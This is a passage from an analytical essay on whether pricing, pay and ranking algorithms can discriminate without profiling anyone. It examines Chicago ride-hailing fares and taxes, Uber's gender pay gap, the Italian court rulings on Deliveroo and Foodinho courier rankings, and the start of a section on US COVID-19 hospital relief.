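They could not check, because the city lists only completed trips, not requests. If drivers keep refusing to go somewhere, the records show few trips and demand looks low, even if many people are waiting. The records also do not mark surge pricing, so Schneider (2020) had to infer it from the fares to map it for Chicago.

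Slower trips could explain much of the pattern, since riders pay by the minute. For drop-offs, the effect sizes for time per mile, in the last column of the table, are close to those for fare per mile on every trait. This doesn't prove that trip time causes the fare differences, because two measures can differ between groups by the same amount without one causing the other. A regression of fares on time, distance and neighbourhood would be a better test. Pandey and Caliskan accept that trip time may explain the higher fares in non-white and poor areas.

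They also ran the analysis on 10.3 million taxi trips and found no significant link between fare per mile and either ethnicity or poverty. Taxis also have a fixed starting charge, which raises the fare per mile on short trips, so this is some evidence that short trips are not the whole explanation. But people take taxis for different journeys than ride-hailing cars, and the taxi data covered only 820 tracts. Taxi fares per mile were clearly higher for drop-offs in younger neighbourhoods, with an effect of 0.52, so a plain meter can produce most of an age gap without surge pricing.

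Figures in *Taxing Ride-sharing*, by the economist Mario Leccese (2024), show the importance of trip length more clearly. Leccese grouped Chicago's 77 community areas by the ethnicity shared by at least 60% of their residents. The table gives average fares for weekday trips between 6 and 10 a.m. in late 2019 and the first days of 2020. The Loop is Chicago's central business district.

| Destination | From Black areas | From White areas |
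|---|---|---|
| The Loop | $17.75 ($2.39 a mile) | $14.13 ($3.30 a mile) |
| Other job centres | $17.41 ($2.81 a mile) | $14.41 ($3.80 a mile) |
| Elsewhere | $13.03 ($3.78 a mile) | $17.65 ($3.27 a mile) |

In every row, the area with the lower fare per trip has the higher price per mile. Dividing the fare by the price per mile gives a rough trip length, which is shorter for that area each time. Over the whole day, riders leaving Black areas paid more per trip but less per mile than riders leaving White areas. Weighted by the number of trips, Leccese's figures average $14.38 a trip and $3.49 a mile from Black areas, and $13.11 a trip and $4.04 a mile from White areas.

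This doesn't quite contradict Pandey and Caliskan, who counted all non-white groups together, weighted every tract equally and covered a different period. But it undermines the simple claim that riders in Chicago's non-white neighbourhoods pay more. The cost of the trip probably matters most to someone who has to get to work, and a long trip is expensive partly because of where the jobs are. To find out whether the algorithm adds to that cost, one should compare trips of the same length and duration at the same time of day.

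Pandey and Caliskan may also have missed a burden on poorer neighbourhoods by excluding shared rides, which were priced separately. Vice's *UberPool Fare Hikes Hit Low-Income Neighborhoods in Chicago Hardest, Analysis Shows* describes a Reuters analysis of the same city data, in which shared fares rose sharply during 2019 while single fares stayed stable.

### From neighbourhoods to riders

Even a perfect comparison of neighbourhoods would not show what members of each group paid. The group gap defined earlier depends on where each group takes its trips, but the census records where people live. Leccese warns that most ride-hailing users in a mainly Black area could be White.

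Suppose equal numbers of trips start in two districts, with an average fare of $10 in the first and $12 in the second. Non-white people make up 20% of residents in the first district and 80% in the second. If riders in each district have the same racial makeup as residents, non-white riders pay $11.60 on average and white riders $10.40, a gap of $1.20. If half the riders in the second district are white instead, the gap falls to 66 cents. If 80% of them are white, there is no gap, though the average fare in each district has not changed.

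The error can also run the other way. Let p with the subscripts B and z be the average fare that members of group B pay in district z, and likewise for A. Then

$$\bar p_B-\bar p_A=\sum_z p_{A,z}\,[P(z\mid B)-P(z\mid A)]+\sum_z P(z\mid B)\,[p_{B,z}-p_{A,z}]$$

The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from travelling in different districts, and the second is the part that comes from paying different fares within the same district. If the pricing formula doesn't use profiles, the second part can arise only because people take different trips or travel at different times, whereas personalised pricing could make it large even if all districts had the same average fare. The averages Chicago publishes cover everyone in a district, so they are not enough to calculate either sum.

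The problem is worse for drop-offs, because many people get out somewhere they don't live. Half of all trips begin or end downtown, according to the City of Chicago, and a passenger dropped off there may live in any part of the city. The strongest ethnic result in Pandey and Caliskan's study is for drop-offs.

Uber and Lyft raised similar objections when the study first appeared. Uber told VentureBeat that correlation was not causation and that the analysis might have left out land use, trip purpose and time of day. Lyft also mentioned trip purpose and time of day, but said it appreciated research into unintentional discrimination. In Block Club Chicago's *Uber, Lyft Charges More for Riders Going to Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods* (2020), a Lyft spokesperson called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said that race played no part in the company's dynamic pricing.

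Pandey and Caliskan agreed that their findings gave no direct insight into causes, but maintained that the findings "precisely quantify the unintentional disparate impact" on disadvantaged neighbourhoods. "Precisely" is too strong, because the measured effect can change direction depending on whether fares are measured per trip or per mile. The companies' reply is also incomplete. If residents of some neighbourhoods have to travel at busier times, the time of day would explain their higher average fare, but they would still have to pay it. The companies could settle much of this dispute by releasing data on requests and drivers.

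### A tax that raised fares unevenly

A change in Chicago's ride tax provides better evidence on how the same shock affects different districts. On 6 January 2020 the city raised the tax on a single ride from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime trips to or from a downtown zone, and to $1.25 for other trips. Leccese compared fares in the 29 weekdays on either side of that date, and subtracted the change around the same Monday a year earlier to remove seasonal changes. Comparing each area with itself over time avoids many of the problems of comparing one neighbourhood with another.

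The tax on a daytime trip to the Loop rose by $2.28. Fares for these trips rose by $2.44 from Black areas and $1.99 from White areas, so riders from Black areas bore 107% of the tax increase and riders from White areas bore 87%. Over all trips, the average fare rose by $0.98 from Black areas and $0.81 from White areas. The largest average rise was $1.28, from Asian areas, which had far fewer trips. *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes?* (Leccese, 2022), an earlier version of the study, drew the boundaries differently and found rises of $0.97 from Black areas and $0.75 from White areas. It put the total loss to riders from Black areas at more than $17,000 a day.

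Leccese's explanation is that people with fewer alternatives are less able to avoid a higher fare. Staples could charge more where rival shops were far away for the same reason. Fares for trips to the Loop rose about 29 cents less for each extra train station per square mile. Poverty did not drive the increases, since among areas with similar access to trains and cars, fares for these trips rose about 8 cents more for each extra $10,000 of median income.

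Riders' responses fit the explanation less well. If riders in Black areas had fewer alternatives, their trips should have fallen less than trips from White areas when fares rose. Instead, morning trips to the Loop fell by 17% from Black areas after a fare rise of about 14%, and by about 11% from White areas after a similar percentage rise. The estimate for White areas is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the comparison is hard to explain but does not refute the explanation.

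The tax is still the clearest case in Chicago of a uniform change with unequal effects. The city taxed similar trips equally wherever the riders lived, but the companies passed more of the tax on to riders in some areas than in others. These results are for areas, so the warning about inferring who the riders are applies here too.

### Discounts for disadvantaged areas

*Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making* (Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi, 2023) proposes discounts on all trips that begin or end in an "economically disconnected area". A regional planning agency uses this term for neighbourhoods with many low-income households and many residents who belong to minorities or speak limited English. About a third of Chicago's residents live in these areas.

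One version, FairRide, uses a pricing model fitted only to trips in these areas, so the discount varies. The other, FixedFairRide, gives every such trip the same percentage discount and searches for the percentage that produces the most trips. One measure of the result is the average number of trips taken by residents of disadvantaged areas divided by the average for everyone else. In simulations with Chicago data from 2021, FairRide increased trips in disadvantaged areas and did better on this ratio than the other pricing models the researchers tried.

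If the government pays for the discount, companies and drivers receive the full fare, and the city can cap the discount percentage. Suppose a 15% discount on a $14 fare increases the number of trips from 100 to 110. The subsidy is $2.10 a trip, or $231 in total, which is $23.10 for each additional trip. Most of the money goes to people who would have travelled anyway, so the subsidy can make their travel cheaper but is an expensive way to increase travel.

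If the company pays for the discounts, Saxena and colleagues require that its total revenue not fall. Unless it raises other fares, trips in the discounted areas must then increase by about 18% to offset a 15% discount, and by 43% to offset a 30% discount. Drivers would do more work for the same total revenue, so Saxena and colleagues add a minimum average fare to keep trips worthwhile for them.

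It is doubtful that riders would respond that strongly, because the method used to predict their response requires details that the city's data lack. The method compares trips just below and just above the point where the app rounds the surge multiplier up, for instance from 1.4 to 1.5. On a trip with a normal fare of $10, that step adds $1, but the city rounds published fares to the nearest $2.50. The method also requires the number of people who saw a price and declined it, and the city's records contain only completed trips. A small trial with real discounts would be more informative than further simulation.

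The company needs only a map to run this scheme, so it can reduce a gap between districts without profiling anyone. But because the discount targets places rather than riders, a wealthy visitor leaving a restaurant in a disadvantaged area gets it, while a poor rider travelling between two other districts does not. University of Michigan's *Would $1 rideshare fee affect wealthier or working-class Philadelphians more?* reports that only 17% of Chicago's trips started or ended in community areas with household incomes below $50,000. That keeps the cost of a discount down, but it also means that many of the poorest residents may rarely use these services.

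### Whether everyone still gets the same fare

All of this assumes that two people who request the same trip at the same moment get the same price. If fares were instead based on an estimate of what each rider would pay, the algorithm would be profiling its users, but the district averages in Chicago's data could look exactly the same.

Different prices on two phones would not prove that this is happening. VentureBeat mentions research in which Uber users a few metres apart could get dramatically different fares. Uber divides cities into surge areas with separate multipliers, so two people on opposite sides of a boundary can see different prices even if the company knows nothing about them.

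Another approach is to build a model that imitates the pricing formula and look for what the model fails to explain. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on Chicago's 2023 ride-hailing trips to predict fares from distance, duration, time and location. They used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost by Uber or Lyft. The predicted fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15% of trips and clearly above it for less than 1%, so the audit gives little evidence that ride-hailing companies overcharge compared with taxis. It did not compare neighbourhoods, and ride-hailing could be cheaper than taxis everywhere but still cost more in some neighbourhoods than in others.

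The researchers' model explained 70% of the variation in fares, with a typical error of $5.35. Surge pricing, unusual routes, rounding or personal pricing could account for the rest. The data has no rider identifiers, so researchers can't check whether the same people repeatedly pay more than the model predicts. A direct test would use many accounts with different histories to request the same trip from the same spot at the same moment, and repeat this often enough to average out the effect of the few seconds between requests. Companies could also give auditors the list of inputs to the fare. Without such a test or disclosure, outsiders can't confirm that Uber and Lyft still use a profile-free formula like the one researchers have assumed for Chicago.

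## One pay formula for all drivers, and a gap between men and women

Uber originally paid drivers a fixed rate per mile and per minute, the same for women and men, and took a commission. Women who drove for Uber in the United States still earned about 7% less per hour than men. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), a team of economists that included an Uber employee, studied this gap in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, using records of more than a million drivers.

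Many common explanations for a pay gap don't apply to Uber drivers. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Uber Pay Gap* (2018) quotes the researchers' reasons. Drivers did not negotiate their rates, and they did not earn more per hour for working long weeks, as people in some professions can. The algorithm did not use gender. Riders gave men and women similar average ratings, and cancellation rates were about the same.

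### Where the 7% came from

Cook and colleagues attributed the whole gap to driving speed, experience on the platform and where people drove. The usual way to divide up such a gap is

$$\bar y_M-\bar y_F=\sum_k \beta_k\,(\bar x_{k,M}-\bar x_{k,F})+r$$

Here y is the logarithm of hourly pay, so the left side is roughly the percentage gap between men (M) and women (F). Each x is a factor such as speed, and its β measures how much pay rises with that factor among drivers who are otherwise alike. If men had 10% more of a factor, and each extra 1% of it raised pay by 0.2%, that factor would add 2 percentage points to the gap. The remainder r is the part of the gap that the factors don't explain, and it was about zero.

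Speed contributed most to the pay gap. Men drove 2.2% faster on average and completed more trips per hour, which accounted for nearly half the gap, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Experience and location together accounted for slightly more than half.

Experience matters because drivers learn things on the job, such as where to wait and which requests to decline. John List, one of the economists, told a podcast that women have more constraints on their time, such as taking a child to school, and so gain less experience. Where drivers worked depended largely on where they lived and, to a lesser extent, on safety. The researchers did not find that a preference for particular hours affected men and women differently.

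### How speed changes hourly pay

Suppose a driver receives $2 per trip, $1 per mile and 20 cents per minute. Every trip is six miles long, and drivers spend ten unpaid minutes between trips.

| | Faster driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 24 mph | 20 mph |
| Time per trip | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Pay per trip | $11.00 | $11.60 |
| Time per trip, including the wait | 25 minutes | 28 minutes |
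| Pay per hour | $26.40 | $24.86 |

The faster driver earns less on each trip but 6% more per hour. Finishing three minutes sooner costs that driver 60 cents in time pay, but either driver earns more than $1.20 in an average three minutes. If low demand stretched the wait to 40 minutes, both drivers would make exactly $12 an hour. The reward for speed therefore depends on demand as well as the formula.

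The example also raises a doubt about the speed estimate. At these rates, driving 2.2% faster increases hourly pay by only about 0.7%. The increase must be less than 2.2% under any formula of this type, because driving faster shortens only the driving part of the hour. But the part of the 7% gap attributed to speed is nearly half, or more than 3%. The figures may come from different samples, since the researchers also analysed Chicago separately, or faster drivers may differ in other ways, such as finding their next passenger sooner. It is safer to treat "nearly half" as the share associated with speed than as the effect of driving faster.

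### Whether an explained gap is discrimination

Marginal Revolution concluded, "It's not discrimination." The case for this is strong. A man and a woman who drive the same trip in the same time get the same pay, and drivers who earn more per hour have usually carried more passengers or worked where drivers were scarcer. Nobody treated women worse because of their sex. If Uber paid women a higher rate to close the gap, it would be paying men less for the same trip because they are men.

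But explaining the whole gap does not by itself show that the pay formula doesn't discriminate. In the swimming pool case, pension status fully explained who swam for free, but the rule was still direct discrimination because the pension age differed by sex. Driving speed is different, because the law doesn't set one speed for women and another for men, so the pool case doesn't show that the pay formula is direct discrimination.

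On the opposing view, the company chose what to reward and should have to justify that choice. Suppose it kept the $2 per trip but paid 55 cents per mile and 35 cents per minute. The slower driver would still earn $24.86 an hour, but the faster driver would earn $25.32, so the advantage would fall from 6% to 2%. Neither formula uses a driver's sex or requires a profile. If men tend to drive faster, the original formula produces a larger gap between men and women, which makes the new one a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative.

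Uber could reply that riders want to arrive sooner and that a higher rate per minute rewards slow driving. This is a reasonable defence, but the study weakens it a little because Cook and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to drivers' preferences. If men would drive just as fast for a smaller reward for speed, the larger one does little to shorten trips. Uber could still argue that people who complete more trips should earn more.

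Pay differences due to location are harder to judge. Higher pay in an area that drivers avoid can bring cars to riders who would otherwise wait. But if women avoid the area because they are more likely to be assaulted there, men receive the same premium for taking a smaller risk. Removing the premium would leave riders worse off, so it would make more sense to reduce the danger, perhaps by checking riders' identities. That would probably close only a small part of the gap, since safety mattered less than where drivers lived.

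The company could more easily reduce the part of the gap that comes from experience, by giving new drivers some of the knowledge that others acquire over thousands of trips. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where drivers asked for something similar. One suggested that Uber advise drivers which hours to work, and another complained that the company invested heavily in AI but not in tools for drivers.

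Uber could settle part of the disagreement with an experiment. It could shift some pay from miles to minutes in randomly chosen cities, keep average pay the same, and measure the gap between men and women, riders' waiting times and accidents. The old rates would be hard to defend if the gap shrank and service did not get worse, but easier to justify if riders waited much longer. Uber could also check location records to see whether the faster drivers were breaking speed limits, which would be a poor reason to pay them more.

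Other evidence would help separate preferences from constraints. Researchers could compare men and women who live in the same neighbourhood, and see whether women start working in areas they had avoided after safety improves there. They could also ask women who quit early whether they had found better work, faced harassment or couldn't fit the job around childcare. This evidence would show how much a different formula would cost, but it wouldn't settle whether equal pay for equal trips is the right standard of fairness.

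### Differences by ethnicity in Chicago

Liu and colleagues, who compared Chicago's ride-hailing and taxi fares, also studied drivers' pay, using a 2021 survey with 7,021 responses. Nearly 3,000 of these had usable answers for most comparisons. Hourly wages differed significantly by ethnicity, health insurance, time on the platform and weekly hours, but not by age or education. Ethnicity had the strongest effect in a regression that included every factor tested. Asian drivers reported the lowest wages of any ethnic group, with a median of $12 to $13 an hour.

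These differences are much less informative than the gap between men and women in Uber's own records. Drivers on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were among the lowest paid, but low pay may be why they had Medicaid. Drivers who said they had more than ten years on the platform also reported low wages, but Uber carried its first passengers only in 2010, so some of them may have been counting earlier work as taxi drivers.

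An hourly wage also depends on which hours a driver counts. Binns and colleagues found that British Uber drivers averaged £29.46 an hour between 2020 and 2024 if only trips and journeys to pick-ups counted as work, and £15.98 if waiting for requests counted too. Two drivers with identical earnings could therefore report very different hourly wages in a survey.

Liu and colleagues suggest that bias could enter through customer ratings. If riders rate Asian drivers lower for the same service, and ratings affect which trips drivers get, the riders' prejudice would disadvantage those drivers even if the algorithm does not use ethnicity. The similar ratings of men and women at Uber don't rule this out, since riders may be biased about ethnicity but not sex. The researchers say they could not separate discrimination from other causes. That would require trip records matched with drivers' ethnicity.

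### Pay without a fixed formula

Uber has since replaced fixed rates in many American cities with upfront fares, which offer the driver a set amount before the trip. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Uber said these fares depend on base fares, the estimated length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing. The company also said it had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for more than six months. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch objected that the algorithm's secrecy made this impossible to verify.

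All the factors Uber listed describe the trip, so a system that used only those would still be profile-free. But it could widen the gap between fast and slow drivers. If both drivers in the example received $11.60 for the trip, based on an estimate of 18 minutes, the faster one would no longer lose time pay for finishing sooner. That driver would earn $27.84 an hour, 12% more than the slower driver, rather than 6% more.

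Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the rest of Britain by that summer. The driver's pay and the passenger's fare now vary separately. Binns and colleagues worked with 258 drivers who had used their data protection rights to get their records from Uber, covering more than 1.5 million trips. Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Two drivers who bring in the same revenue may now earn different amounts, which weakens the argument that everyone gets equal pay for equal output.

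For 114 drivers, the records covered the year before and the year after the change. Their average pay, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Some of the later gap between them is inevitable, because the researchers grouped drivers by how their pay had changed. The groups did not clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience, so the experience effect from the American study does not seem to explain who gained. Those who gained tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as the number of drivers on the road.

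It is unclear whether Uber now profiles drivers to set their pay. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us", and on offering each driver the right trip at the right price. If that means predicting which offers a driver will accept, it is profiling. But most of the variation in pay still comes from the trips themselves. A model that Binns and colleagues trained and tested on trips from the same year explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2023 and 89% in 2024, about as much as before the change.

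This doesn't rule out a gap between men and women. Women made up only 4% of the sample, or about ten drivers. If the standard deviation of pay per trip is half the average, a 7% gap would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in pay, so a model could predict pay very well and still miss the gap. A direct comparison would also be unreliable with so few women.

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, argues that Uber now has to pay only the minimum that any driver will accept. Uber replied to related criticism from drivers by saying that drivers have full control over which trips they take and that upfront prices help them decide. Both claims could be true. If women had fewer other jobs that fit around childcare, they might accept lower offers, and a system that learned from which offers drivers accepted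 could pay women less without knowing their sex.

Sherman's 2026 study does not test this possibility. According to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, it covers about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years, and three people are too few to compare men with women. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports that their pay stayed about the same while fares rose steeply, so higher fares do not necessarily benefit drivers.

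The best recent figures come from Uber's own *Gender Pay Gap Report 2025* (2026), which gives the hourly pay gap between male and female British drivers in April 2025. A positive number means that men earned more.

| Drivers licensed in | Median gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| London | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| England and Wales outside London | −0.7% | 0.1% |
| Scotland | 6.8% | 7.5% |

About half of the women driving in London were in the lowest-paid quarter of drivers, and only about an eighth were in the highest-paid quarter. Dynamic pricing can't be the whole reason, because it applied across the country and the rest of England and Wales had no such gap. Speed is also a doubtful explanation, because London traffic gives drivers less opportunity to go faster, unless men and women differ much more in how they drive there than elsewhere. Differences in experience, or in where drivers live and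 work, seem more plausible.

Bonuses were unequal in London too. About 83% of men and 74% of women received one, and the median bonus was 41.5% lower for women. Uber counts promotions and incentive payments as bonuses, so women who drive fewer hours may miss out if the incentives require a certain number of trips. The company does not explain the gaps in its report, though it has the trip records needed to repeat the American analysis for London.

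## A shift-booking ranking that treated every absence alike

Deliveroo's food couriers in Italy usually had to book their hours in advance. Until November 2020, the company let couriers with better attendance records book first. Three trade unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court of first instance, ruled that the system was discriminatory because it ignored the reasons for absences. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an Italian law article, describes the ruling as probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination.

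### How the ranking worked

Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the booking calendar for the following week. According to the company's witness, the 15% of couriers with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. Later groups could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left.

Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He estimated that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third, where he sometimes got none. This was one man's experience, but the company's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

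Two statistics determined a courier's group. *Reliability* fell when a courier booked a session but neither cancelled it nor logged in within its first 15 minutes. *Participation* counted how often the courier was available at the busiest times, between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Deliveroo told the Italian data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that both statistics covered the previous 14 days and that it froze them each Sunday (*Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021).

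Deliveroo said that couriers could cancel a session right up to its start without affecting their statistics. But its website warned that if a courier cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, that day would count in the 14-day calculation and might lower the statistics. Prisco said that cancelling weekend sessions late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. The court concluded that a late cancellation could harm a courier, at least through the participation score. It also noted that Deliveroo had never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics, though it was best placed to do so.

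Commentators often connect the ruling with "Frank", Deliveroo's name for one of its algorithms, as Purificato (2021) does in the subtitle of *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics. The regulator also describes the two systems separately.

### Two couriers with the same record

Suppose reliability is the number of sessions a rider attended divided by the number they booked and did not cancel. This is a simplification, since Deliveroo did not disclose its formula. Anna and Bruno each book 25 one-hour sessions over 14 days, including all six busy weekend evenings. Both have perfect scores until the second Saturday, when Bruno joins a strike and misses the two sessions he has booked that evening.

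If the company excused e absences, it could leave them out of the calculation:

$$r=\frac{a}{b},\qquad r_{\text{excused}}=\frac{a}{b-e}$$

| | Anna | Bruno | Bruno, if excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Sessions counted | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Reliability | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Busy evenings worked | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

If it takes 95% to get into the first group, Bruno now has to wait until 3 p.m. on Monday to book. By Prisco's estimates, that leaves him about 15 hours of work instead of 40. He has therefore lost two hours' pay and the chance to book about 25 hours because of a two-hour strike. The missed evening is still in the 14-day count on the following Sunday, so it can delay his booking again.

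The result would be the same if Bruno had stayed at home with flu or a sick child, or had gone to the cinema, because the ranking scores all of these absences the same way.

Because the groups were fixed percentages of couriers, the penalty also depended on what other couriers did. If everyone had missed the same number of sessions on Saturday, all the scores would have fallen and Bruno would have kept roughly the same rank. If only a few had gone on strike, they would have fallen behind everyone else, so the ranking gave couriers a reason not to be among the first to join. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that couriers had told her union they feared losing future work as well as that day's pay if they went on strike.

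### From equal treatment to indirect discrimination

The unions relied on an Italian decree that implements an EU directive on equal treatment at work. The decree covers religion, personal beliefs, disability, age and sexual orientation, but does not mention trade unions. The court followed a 2020 judgment by Italy's highest civil court that "personal beliefs" include union membership and activity. Purificato explains that this interpretation let the unions sue over collective discrimination without naming a victim, and gave them a lighter burden of proof. The couriers' disputed employment status did not matter, because Italian law extends the same protection to self-employed couriers.

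The unions first had to present facts from which the court could presume discrimination. They could have used statistics, but they relied on Deliveroo's contract, its web pages and witnesses. Deliveroo then had to prove that the system did not discriminate or that it was justified.

The Bologna court had almost the reverse of the evidence in Chicago, where researchers had tens of millions of fares but not the pricing formula. Nobody showed the court how strikers' scores compared with other couriers'. But the judge knew enough about the rule to work out its effect, since any courier who missed a booked session to strike would lose points.

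Deliveroo replied that couriers could protect their scores by logging in and refusing every order. But the app let them log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to go to the workplace, and a sick courier might not have been able to leave home. Couriers could also cancel in advance, but the court pointed out that this would let the company replace them, which would make the strike useless.

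Deliveroo's main defence was that the rule was the same for everyone. The system recorded that a courier had missed a session and took no account of the reason, which Deliveroo considered appropriate for self-employed people. The company called this "unawareness", and the unions called it "blindness". The court held that this was what made the system discriminatory, because it treated a courier who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child like one who stayed away for a trivial reason. Treating different situations the same, it said, is typical of indirect discrimination. Under European human rights law, too, different situations may require different treatment.

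Deliveroo's procedures weakened its defence. The company already made exceptions for couriers who could not continue working after an accident and for failures of its system. Staff could then use a program that simulated attendance to preserve the courier's score. Deliveroo could therefore excuse absences, but had decided not to do so for strikes.

Deliveroo also argued that the ranking helped couriers as a whole by encouraging them to give up sessions they did not intend to work. The judge did not object to encouraging early cancellation, but objected that couriers who missed a session or cancelled late could not offer a proven and legally relevant reason. This suggests a less discriminatory alternative, which is to keep the penalty but waive it for couriers with such reasons. Deliveroo might have replied that checking excuses is expensive and that some couriers would invent them, but the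 order records no such argument. The company mostly repeated that the couriers were self-employed, which the court did not accept as a justification.

Making booking optional did not help Deliveroo's case either. Couriers could in principle log in without a booking if there was room, but the court found that bookings might take up most or all of the available sessions. Prisco said he had never managed to find a free session. Deliveroo had told the regulator in June 2020 that it did not yet have any free log-in zones in Italy.

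### An abandoned system and a hypothetical victim

Deliveroo stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to close the case. The judge refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the old system was discriminatory, and the company had conceded neither. Since the ranking no longer existed, the court had no need to order Deliveroo to stop using it. It instead ordered the company to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000 plus legal costs.

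Matteo Sarzana of Deliveroo complained that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination emerged" at the trial, according to DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against ‘discriminatory’ Deliveroo rider-ranking algorithm*. The unions did not identify a courier who had lost work by striking, so the size of the harm is unknown. But the legal test is whether a rule *can* put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the unions had a good case that Deliveroo's ranking could.

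The reasoning is strongest for strikes. The court said the same considerations applied to illness, disability and childcare, but the decree does not list ordinary illness or childcare as protected grounds. A courier with a chronic condition that amounts to a disability would have a much stronger claim than one who caught flu.

Lawyers also disagree about the type of discrimination. The court called it indirect, and De Petris (2024) also treats algorithmic discrimination as indirect, but Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell’ordinamento italiano*, classes the Bologna case as direct discrimination on union grounds. The unions had alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time couriers began to organise strikes, in 2017 and 2018. Proof that the company designed the ranking to deter strikes would have greatly strengthened the case for direct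 discrimination, but the court did not find this.

### When missing information does the harm

The Garante found in July 2021 that Deliveroo's ranking was profiling under the GDPR, because the company used personal data to evaluate couriers' reliability and availability, and the scores affected their access to work. Because the ranking profiled couriers, the judgment doesn't show that a system without profiles can discriminate. The ranking was closer to an attribute-blind system, since it scored individuals without using their union activity or health.

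Bruno lost work because the calculation included his absence but left out the fact that would have excused it. His score would have fallen even if nobody could have guessed that he belonged to a union, so his case differs from the usual worry about such systems, which is that the remaining data will reveal the missing trait. Removing more information could make the problem worse. If Deliveroo had also stopped recording accidents, injured couriers would have lost their places too.

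The same thing could happen without a profile. Suppose a grocer charges every customer €5 for a missed delivery. Someone rushed to hospital pays as much as someone who forgot, and if disabled customers have more medical emergencies, they will pay more on average, even though the grocer has evaluated nobody. The harm is more limited than in Bruno's case, though, because the fee does not affect future orders.

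Collecting more information is not always the best remedy. Deliveroo would need to know that Bruno was on strike to excuse him, and that a courier was sick to excuse that absence. The GDPR gives special protection to data on health and trade union membership, with good reason, since a hostile manager could use a list of strikers to punish them directly. The problem came from counting absences while ignoring the reasons for them. Deliveroo solved it by no longer using the statistics to decide who could book first, so it did not have to ask anyone for a reason.

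A later case suggests that asking couriers why they missed a session may not be enough to avoid discrimination. In November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled against Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, which also let couriers with higher scores book earlier. Missed sessions counted for only 5% of the score, but the court still held that penalising them discriminated indirectly against strikers. The court said that letting couriers declare the reason for an absence would not fix this, because they can also strike lawfully without declaring it. The Bologna court had objected that Deliveroo's couriers could not justify their absences, but if the Palermo court is right, letting them report a strike would not have made the ranking lawful.

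The Palermo court also rejected two other parts of the score, which rewarded couriers for the number of deliveries they had made in the past 28 days and for working at busy times, around dinner at weekends and on holidays. Foodinho did not know its couriers' personal circumstances, and the court held that ignoring them disadvantaged couriers whose age, disability or family duties made them less productive or less available. Rewarding work at busy times also disadvantaged Jewish couriers who keep the Sabbath.

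This goes much further than excusing an absence. Almost any measure of output will favour people who are healthy and have no one to care for, and correcting for that could require a company to learn a lot about its workers' private lives. Foodinho made the court's task easier by offering no specific business reason for the criteria. It said the score protected couriers by giving them access to work on objective grounds. Another company might be able to justify rewarding weekend work by showing that it could not otherwise meet demand.

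In June 2021 the data protection regulator fined Foodinho €2.6 million and told it to check that its booking and dispatch algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). A company that lacks the data to measure discriminatory effects can still do what the Bologna court did and work out how the rule would affect a worker who is on strike or caring for someone.

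Italy's decree implementing the EU's 2024 directive on platform work has been in force since 2 December 2026. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) says it ends the algorithm's power to decide couriers' working future. Having a manager make such decisions would not have helped Bruno if the manager saw only the 92%.

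## Relief money shared out by hospital revenue

In April 2020, the United States shared out its first COVID-19 relief for hospitals with a formula that used only the past income of each hospital or medical practice. Unlike Deliveroo's ranking, which scored individual couriers, this formula did not profile patients, because it contained no data about them. Researchers soon found that places where many Black people lived had greater needs than other places with the same level of funding.

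Congress created the Provider Relief Fund that spring and eventually put $178 billion into it. Hospitals and other providers could use the money to cover the extra costs of COVID-19 or to replace revenue lost, for instance, by postponing other treatment. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to use the most efficient payment systems practicable but did not tell it to reduce health disparities, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023).

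### Two cents for each dollar of revenue

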